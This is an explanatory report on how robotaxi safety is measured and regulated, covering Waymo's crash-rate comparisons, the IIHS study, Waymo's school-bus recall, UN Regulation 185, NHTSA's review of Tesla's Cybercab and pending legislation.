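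Feakins and colleagues' objection to risk cases is less convincing. A risk case is an argument that a system is dangerous, and some researchers want reviewers to read one alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that reading both would fail. A document written by someone trying to prove the danger is also an obvious remedy for the bias that Leveson describes.

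Feakins and colleagues report a broader criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that writing safety cases makes developers reason worse and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case requires developers to collect such evidence throughout development. That is true of a well-run case, but if a developer can't yet support any convincing claim that its model is safe, an honest list of the evidence and the open doubts would be more useful than an argument that looks finished.

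## Measuring safety after deployment

A safety case contains predictions about how often a fleet will hurt people, and the fleet's record on the road can confirm or contradict them. The obvious check is to compare the fleet's crashes per mile with those of human drivers. The two rates come from different reporting systems, so a careless comparison can be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction.

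### Making the crash rates comparable

In the United States, companies report crashes under NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. It covers crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. For the first four years, companies had to report almost any contact. IIHS points out that a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. Human drivers report much less. According to an NHTSA estimate that Waymo cites, police receive no report of 60% of crashes that damage only property and 32% of those that injure someone.

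One solution is to compare only crashes serious enough that both reporting systems record most of them, such as those in which an airbag deploys. Another is to adjust the human figures for unreported crashes. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, 100 crashes in police records represent about 147 actual crashes (100 ÷ 0.68). This adjustment uses a national average, and reporting rates may vary by city.

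The human benchmark also has to reflect the roads where the robotaxis drive. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and gives more weight to the human crash rate in the cells where its cars drive most. In data through July 2024, this raised the benchmark by 18% to 29%, depending on the type of crash, according to release notes from Waymo (2025). The adjustment makes Waymo look better, but it is right in principle because robotaxis work mostly in dense districts where people crash more often. Waymo can't adjust for time of day in the same way because the human mileage data consists of annual averages.

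A less obvious mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts every vehicle of its own that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look about three-quarters worse than them.

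The crash reporting rules changed on 16 June 2025. Companies can now leave out a crash that injures nobody and causes no more than $1,000 in damage, unless it involves a single vehicle or the automated vehicle strikes something. No human crash data follows the same rule, so Waymo stopped comparing its total for all property damage with a human benchmark. The new rule may also account for some or all of any fall in the number of reports after that date.

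### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the vehicle. Phoenix accounts for 92 million of these, the San Francisco Bay Area for 82 million, Los Angeles for 67 million, Austin for 21 million and Atlanta for 9 million. Waymo publishes the following rates, which include crashes that somebody else caused.

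| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row rests on very few crashes, so it is worth working through:

1. **Expected count.** At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce 0.21 × 271.3, or about 57 crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo's less rounded figures imply 58.
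2. **Observed count.** Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than expected, which leaves 3.
3. **Exact Poisson interval.** Three crashes could come from a fleet whose long-run average over this distance is somewhat higher or lower than three. If the average were 8.77, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be 2.5%. If it were 0.62, the chance of seeing three or more would also be 2.5%. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes.
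4. **Comparison.** Dividing both ends by 58 gives 1% and 15% of the human rate, so the reduction is between 85% and 99%.

This treats the benchmark as exact, which is reasonable because its random error is small after billions of miles of human driving. Errors in the data matter more. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if it is recorded as serious in the police report, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report. Even if three unknown cases were serious, the count would be 6, with an interval from 2.2 to 13.1, and the reduction would still be at least 77%.

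The figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo shows a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but only about two would have been expected there at the human rate. A fleet of average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

The largest reduction is in intersection crashes, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes against 404 expected. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians (93 expected) and 9 with cyclists (65 expected), so the safety gain extends to people outside the car. Rear-end crashes had the smallest reduction, with 88 against 169 expected, and now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. An assessor should look at these closely, because unneeded braking would cause more of them.

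### Does the advantage survive other assumptions?

Waymo chose the methods for this comparison, and they affect the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6. Removing the location adjustment as well would lower it to about 2, assuming that adjustment is still as large as in 2024. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would then be about two-thirds lower than the benchmark, instead of 82% lower.

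Koopman and Widen's risk subsidy is another possible explanation, since Waymo's cars are newer than average and have better safety equipment. Insurance data suggests that this explains only a little. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of vehicles. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo carried out the comparison.

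Robotaxis also often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured this effect using federal reports from all companies. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. For robotaxis with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes, which is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain the whole result. But measuring the risk to passengers would require a crash rate for occupied cars, and nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate it.

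Waymo publishes the identifier of every crash it counts, so outsiders can check its classifications. In October 2024, after two outside readers contacted it, the company revised several methods, including by starting to count injuries of unknown severity, which added four crashes to the earlier totals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles, also describes the basic method.

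### The IIHS study

IIHS researchers made their own comparison in July 2026, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. They ignored damage to expensive sensors because a minor bump can break them. Only 22% of the crashes met this test, including those they marked "maybe".

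Waymo cars without a driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The Waymo rate is 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

The 68% reduction is lower than Waymo's 82% largely because the two figures count different outcomes. The 68% covers all crashes that people would report, including many that hurt nobody. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%.

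In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than the human benchmark. They based that benchmark on the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mostly in the denser city. According to Waymo, California's police records also miss many crashes without injuries, which lowers the human rate further. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the study's benchmark is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's current benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes multiplies the rate by about 1.5, so it can explain only a small part of this fivefold gap. Most of the gap probably comes from where the human drivers were. Waymo's benchmark better matches where its cars drove, but the percentage it reports for San Francisco depends heavily on that choice. Its overall injury crash rate there, 0.67 per million miles, is still well below the lower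 benchmark.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been almost 50% lower than the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

Teoh and colleagues made their own judgements about the crashes, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions. Such descriptions can mislead. Jang had a language model read them, and in 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, the model identified this in only 7. Its answers tended to follow the company's framing of events. People may read more sceptically, and the judgements of Teoh and colleagues have some support, since police were involved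 much more often in crashes they had marked as reportable (68%) than in the others (16%).

In both analyses, automated vehicles rarely ran into the car ahead. Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's cars did so at a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended each other, although the interval for that figure just includes no difference. Jang counted about 12 rear-end crashes in which the automated vehicle hit the car ahead for every 100 in which someone hit it from behind. Human drivers as a group are in each position equally often.

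### Deaths, freeways and other companies

Neither Waymo's data nor the IIHS study establishes a death rate. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but at the human rate in their data only 1.1 would have occurred in 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none a third of the time. (Their data starts in 2021 and therefore leaves out the pedestrian whom an Uber test vehicle killed in 2018.)

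Waymo counts deaths among its serious-injury crashes and doesn't publish them separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. At the human rate in the IIHS study, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo's published figures imply that it has had at most three, unless there are others among the cases with missing police reports. But a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Only a count of zero or one would be convincing evidence that Waymo's rate is lower, which fits the earlier finding that death rates take hundreds of millions of miles to establish.

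Both comparisons exclude freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare. So the low crash rates on city streets can't show that its cars are safe at 65 mph, and the construction-zone recall is a reason not to assume they are. The results don't cover snow either, since Waymo's five cities get hardly any.

Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a crash rate for any other company. They can't judge Tesla's robotaxi service from its crash reports, for example, because ten crashes would be a terrible record over 100,000 miles but an excellent one over 100 million. Tesla would also have to separate miles driven with and without an employee on board, because an employee who can intervene may prevent some crashes. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month,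 place and type of operation, which would solve most of this problem.

Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This method can show which types of crash are unusually common or rare in a fleet, but a fleet with a reassuring mix could still crash far too often.

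The federal reports can also mislead anyone comparing companies. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver for a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 therefore returns 455 crashes from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Towing is a poor measure of severity, because fleet operators tow cars that can't drive themselves after a minor bump. In 791 crashes, only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

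### The school-bus recall

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still do something dangerous. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop, but no collision resulted, so these incidents did not appear in the crash rates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely installs a software release dated 20 August. |
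| 22 September | Its monitoring records the first known case of a car moving off too early. |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation. |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders an urgent software fix. |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars. |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles. |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant's wrong answer. |
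| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. |

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the problem arose when the new release changed how Waymo's software predicts what other road users will do. The change interacted with an older feature that keeps the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on. Neither the feature nor the change was dangerous by itself, so testing them separately could easily have missed the problem.

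NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident in Atlanta that led to the investigation. The car came from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while children were getting off. In Austin, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road, according to a letter from the school district quoted in The Robot Report.

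On 20 November, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop driving while children travel to and from school. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district said five violations had occurred since Waymo wrote to it about the fix on 5 November. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its fixes were sufficient. The five violations don't prove otherwise, because some cars didn't get the new software until 17 November. But the district's count rose from 19 violations at that point to 24 by mid-January.

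In the incident on 12 January, the software did what the recall was supposed to ensure. According to the NTSB, the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it drove on only after the remote assistant made a mistake. Waymo had fixed one cause of the hazard, but another cause produced the same result.

### What "most incidents came after the fix" means

NHTSA opened the new query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal reports that the query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

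The violation rate may have fallen even if most of the violations came after the fix, because the period after it may be much longer and the fleet has grown. Suppose there were 20 violations in the nine weeks before the fix, when the cars drove about 2 million miles a week, and 25 in the next 30 school weeks, at 4 million miles a week. The rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.2 violations per million miles. These violation counts are invented, and the real ones could show a much smaller improvement or none.

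Even if the rate fell by 80%, the remaining rate might not be acceptable. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Human drivers do this often; on 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. A fleet could therefore pass buses illegally less often than the average driver and still fail the careful-driver test, because a careful driver would wait.

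Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because someone has to notice a violation and decide to issue a ticket, and schools are closed for part of that period.

### Monitoring from first signal to proof

The case shows that an operator first has to track leading indicators after release, and an assessor should check for gaps in that tracking. For school buses, a good indicator is the share of encounters in which the car moves off while the stop arm is still out, which the operator can calculate daily from its logs. Another is how often remote assistants give an answer that contradicts what the car has detected. Regulators can't rely on crash reports to learn of illegal passes, because those reports don't cover passes without a crash. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media.

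The operator then triages the signals, deciding which are urgent. It should rank them by what could have happened as well as by what did. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the fix's installation. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. During triage, the operator should therefore also decide how to protect people until the fix is ready. After the flooded-road and construction-zone incidents in 2026, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive within days. It could have done the same around school buses, for example by avoiding streets on bus routes at school hours. This would have disrupted service less than the suspension the district wanted, although riders would have had longer trips.

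When engineers design the fix, they should list the hazard's other causes. A car can pass a stopped school bus because it gives too much weight to getting out of the way, or because a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer. A test of the new software would show that the first cause is gone. Replaying old encounters through that software will not reveal the second unless the test also includes the remote assistants.

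The last step is to show that the fix worked, which takes far less driving for frequent events than for deaths. Suppose that the fleet's cars illegally passed one in 200 stopped school buses before the fix, and that the fleet meets 500 stopped buses each school day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen by at least 90%, to one in 2,000, the operator needs about 3 × 2,000, or 6,000, encounters without a violation, which takes 12 school days. Allowing for one violation raises the number to about 9,500 encounters, and the operator has to decide on this beforehand.

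Waymo's recall report says the fix passed validation before installation, but gives no violation rate afterward. An assessor should ask for the number of encounters with school buses and the number of violations before and after 17 November, along with the cause of each violation. Many school buses, including the one in Austin, carry cameras that record every passing vehicle, so the assessor can compare the company's count with an independent one.

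## How regulators review the assessment

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The two sets have parallel requirements but fall under different treaties. Which treaty a country has joined largely determines whether an outside authority must approve the assessment before the vehicle goes on sale.

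### What the UN rules require

Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, list what a manufacturer has to provide:

- an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life and extends to suppliers;
- a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
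- evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads across the operational design domain (ODD);
- a data recorder in each vehicle;
- prompt reports of critical events after launch, follow-up reports within 30 days in some cases, and safety data every year.

Simulators and other test environments must also meet credibility criteria, according to UN News. A manufacturer therefore needs evidence like Waymo's comparison of simulated runs with track runs.

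The events that a manufacturer must report include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD. If the ODD excludes floods, the manufacturer would have to report a robotaxi that drove into one, even if the car was empty. It might not have to report a robotaxi that illegally passed a stopped school bus, because the car may have stayed inside its ODD and never braked hard.

Regulators are also looking for measurements that give a warning before a crash. In October the European Commission presented research that tested such measurements on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But normal driving is so much more common than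 crashes that most alarms based on this measurement would still be false.

Every vehicle must also have a remote termination function, which switches off the driving system until someone authorises it again. The function is useful if a software version turns out to be dangerous, but, like any fleet-wide command, it needs protection from intruders.

The rules assume that the software does not keep learning on the road in a way that changes how it drives. Otherwise each car would gradually come to differ from the version in the safety case and from every other car in the fleet. Manufacturers can still use and retrain learned models, as long as they release the result as a controlled software update. End-to-end models fit the rules less well because their failures are hard to reproduce or trace to a root cause. Japan has proposed that the UN group identify these problems, discuss whether such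 models need their own requirements, and then consider amendments.

A guidance document dated 13 November explains how to apply both sets of rules, including what evidence to provide and how to structure the safety case. Wording proposed during its drafting describes the careful driver as a "general concept", not a particular model of a driver (GlobalAutoRegs). Manufacturers should explain how they arrived at their version of the concept and how they allowed for national differences. They should also select and interpret any data they use on human drivers appropriately.

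This leaves the approval authority with a lot to judge, since the reference drivers compared earlier gave very different results in the same simulations.

### Type approval and self-certification

Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty and is written for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. The global regulation has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

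| | Type approval | Self-certification |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, Canada |
| What the manufacturer provides before launch | A safety case, test evidence and an audited management system | Its own certification that the vehicle meets the standards |
| Who checks it | A national authority, before sale | The regulator, usually after sale and only if it decides to look |
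| If the evidence is weak | The authority can refuse approval or ask for more | The regulator can investigate and seek a recall, with the cars already on the road |

Once one country grants a vehicle type approval, the manufacturer can sell it without further approval in the other countries that accept that decision. During drafting of the rules, Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's competence also apply to countries that only accept another country's approval. The United Kingdom's representative said that they apply only to the authority granting it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer with a weak safety case therefore has a reason to seek the least demanding authority.

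Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that reject it or choose to apply it later. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to make compliance a condition for selling vehicles at level 3 and above.

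### American review after launch

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These mostly cover equipment and how it performs, so a robotaxi could meet the brake standard and still fail to brake for pedestrians. In June NHTSA proposed to drop that standard's requirement for a hand or foot control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the required stopping distances. The agency treats whether the software brakes at the right moment as a separate matter, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

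NHTSA deals with driving behaviour mainly through its power to investigate defects. In May it opened an investigation into the driverless-car developer Avride after reviewing crash reports and video from Texas. It was concerned about how Avride's system changes lanes and responds to other vehicles and to objects partly blocking the lane. Members of the public can also petition the agency. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla's robotaxis with three links to video footage. Although nobody had reported a crash, NHTSA opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition.

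If an investigation finds a safety defect, the manufacturer has to recall the vehicles, and NHTSA can later examine whether the remedy worked, as it is doing with Waymo's school-bus recall. This process works well for a specific, visible fault. It is much less suited to checking whether a robotaxi company has added up all the risks properly in its safety case, because no federal rule requires the company to submit one before launch.

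Standards for driving behaviour would close part of this gap. In July, Claims Journal reported that the administration was developing them. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one. NHTSA may have little trouble meeting this quota, since it published 14 deregulatory rules on a single day in June.

On 26 June NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary review programme called AV STEP. Companies had indicated that few of them would join, and safety groups had objected that a voluntary scheme wouldn't be comprehensive enough. The agency is taking comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and roadworks. The American delegation supported the UN rules, but they would have no legal force in the United States until NHTSA completed its own rulemaking.

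### The Cybercab examination

Tesla's Cybercab is a robotaxi without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting every applicable standard. The agency opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). Among other things, it is asking how much Tesla's certification relied on the company deciding that some standards don't apply to the car.

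A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. In one, the agency asked how the car meets a standard that requires a foot control to activate the brakes. Others concern mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns, and whether Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car. If it did, it may have broken a separate rule against disabling required equipment (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

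Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. The public version of its reply is one sentence saying that the whole file is confidential business information. NHTSA can still review the answers, but nobody else can check Tesla's reasoning. It is hard to believe that the company's reading of a published brake standard is entirely a trade secret.

By the deadline, the Cybercab had been in commercial service for eight weeks. Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no manual controls, instead applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards, and NHTSA approved it in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Such an exemption limits how many vehicles a company may deploy and for how long. If Tesla's certification stands, other companies will have little reason to apply for an exemption and wait ten months for approval.

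Neither the exemption process nor the audit query establishes whether the car drives safely. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that exemption decisions concern vehicle performance, such as stopping distance, and not the overall safety of the driving software. The audit query examines Tesla's basis for certification. The complaint about speeding in school zones concerns driving, so it goes through the separate defect process. Even a clear finding against Tesla in the audit query might not matter for long, because NHTSA is rewriting its standards on brake pedals and mirrors, though the existing standards remain in force until it finishes.

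### The two bills in Congress

The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill, would make safety cases part of federal law for automated commercial vehicles, mainly trucks over 10,000 pounds. It would not cover most robotaxis. The manufacturer would have to argue that its vehicle is at least as safe as a human-driven commercial vehicle, describe the operational design domain, engineering methods and cybersecurity plan, and certify its own compliance. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* raises the question of how regulators would judge whether a safety case is good enough.

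The bill's benchmark also looks weaker than the UN one because it doesn't specify a careful driver. But the bill is strict on some points. It would require a human on board school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials, and would require remote assistants to work in the United States and hold a commercial licence.

A House committee approved the bill in May, but the full House never voted on it. Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, thought a vote unlikely in the few working days left, though the Democrat due to chair the committee wants to use the bill as a starting point next year. Congress has extended the existing transport programmes to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*).

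The SELF DRIVE Act would cover the robotaxis that the trucking bill leaves out. Its sponsor introduced it in the House on 5 February, and it went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (U.S. Congress' *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research In Vehicle Evolution Act* (2026)). The bill would direct NHTSA to write regulations for automated vehicles, let developers remove manual controls, and require them to prepare safety cases. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. An assessor in the United States shouldn't rely on either passing, but a company that already has a sound safety case would lose little if a similar bill passed later.

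### British and EU vehicle law

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving. The Act aims for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, which makes a misleading safety case much riskier for the people who sign it. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

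Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has set the EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The approval authority audits the safety management system, examines the manufacturer's safety assessment and has the vehicle tested. The rules originally covered only small series of up to 1,500 cars of each type per year.

Unusually for this field, the EU regulation also suggests a numerical limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. That is about a third of the average American rate, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. The limit is only indicative, and a manufacturer may justify another measure.

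### Flexible safety cases or fixed tests

The UN rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring after launch than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained to the forum. The main argument for this approach is that driving systems differ too much for one test to suit them all. A motorway truck and a city robotaxi face different hazards, and a test written for today's designs may be useless for the next generation.

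Fixed tests also have a statistical weakness. Suppose an authority runs 20 pedestrian scenarios and requires a pass in all of them. A system that hits one pedestrian in 50 would be very dangerous, yet it would pass about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). A system that fails half of all encounters would pass about once in a million attempts. A short test can therefore catch systems that fail often, but it provides almost no evidence that a system is as safe as a careful driver.

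Supporters of fixed tests can reply that everybody knows what a pass means, while two safety cases may use different benchmarks, simulators and confidence levels. A small regulator may also not have the staff to find the flaw in a large company's long argument, and enforcing a stopping distance is easier than proving that an argument is unconvincing. China seems to want more detail than the UN rules give, as its representative said that its own regulation builds on the UN draft with additional, more specific provisions.

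Critics also complain that some safety-case rules don't require manufacturers to submit the case routinely. A regulator that sees it only on request may first read it after a serious crash, when the company has a strong incentive to present it favourably. A regulator that receives every case and update may not read most of them, but that is a reason to hire more reviewers or examine a sample, not to leave all the cases with the companies. A manufacturer that has to submit its case before launch will probably write it more carefully, even if nobody reads all of it.

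The best arrangement would use both fixed tests and a safety case submitted before launch. The tests can keep obviously incompetent systems off the road, and the safety case can address the rarer failures that short tests miss. The regulator should also publish a summary with the acceptance criterion and the main unresolved doubts, since a company can protect its trade secrets without hiding how safe it thinks its vehicle needs to be.

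### Outside review of language models

At the end of 2026, outside review of large language models is closer to American self-certification than to type approval. Neither the United States nor the EU generally requires a regulator to approve a model before release. Developers set their own capability thresholds and test against them. Laws in California and the EU require the largest developers to document their safety measures and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Reviewers have few agreed pass marks for these models, whereas NHTSA can measure a car's stopping distance or watch a video of it passing a school bus. A developer can withdraw or change a model that runs on its own servers, much as Waymo can update its fleet, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.
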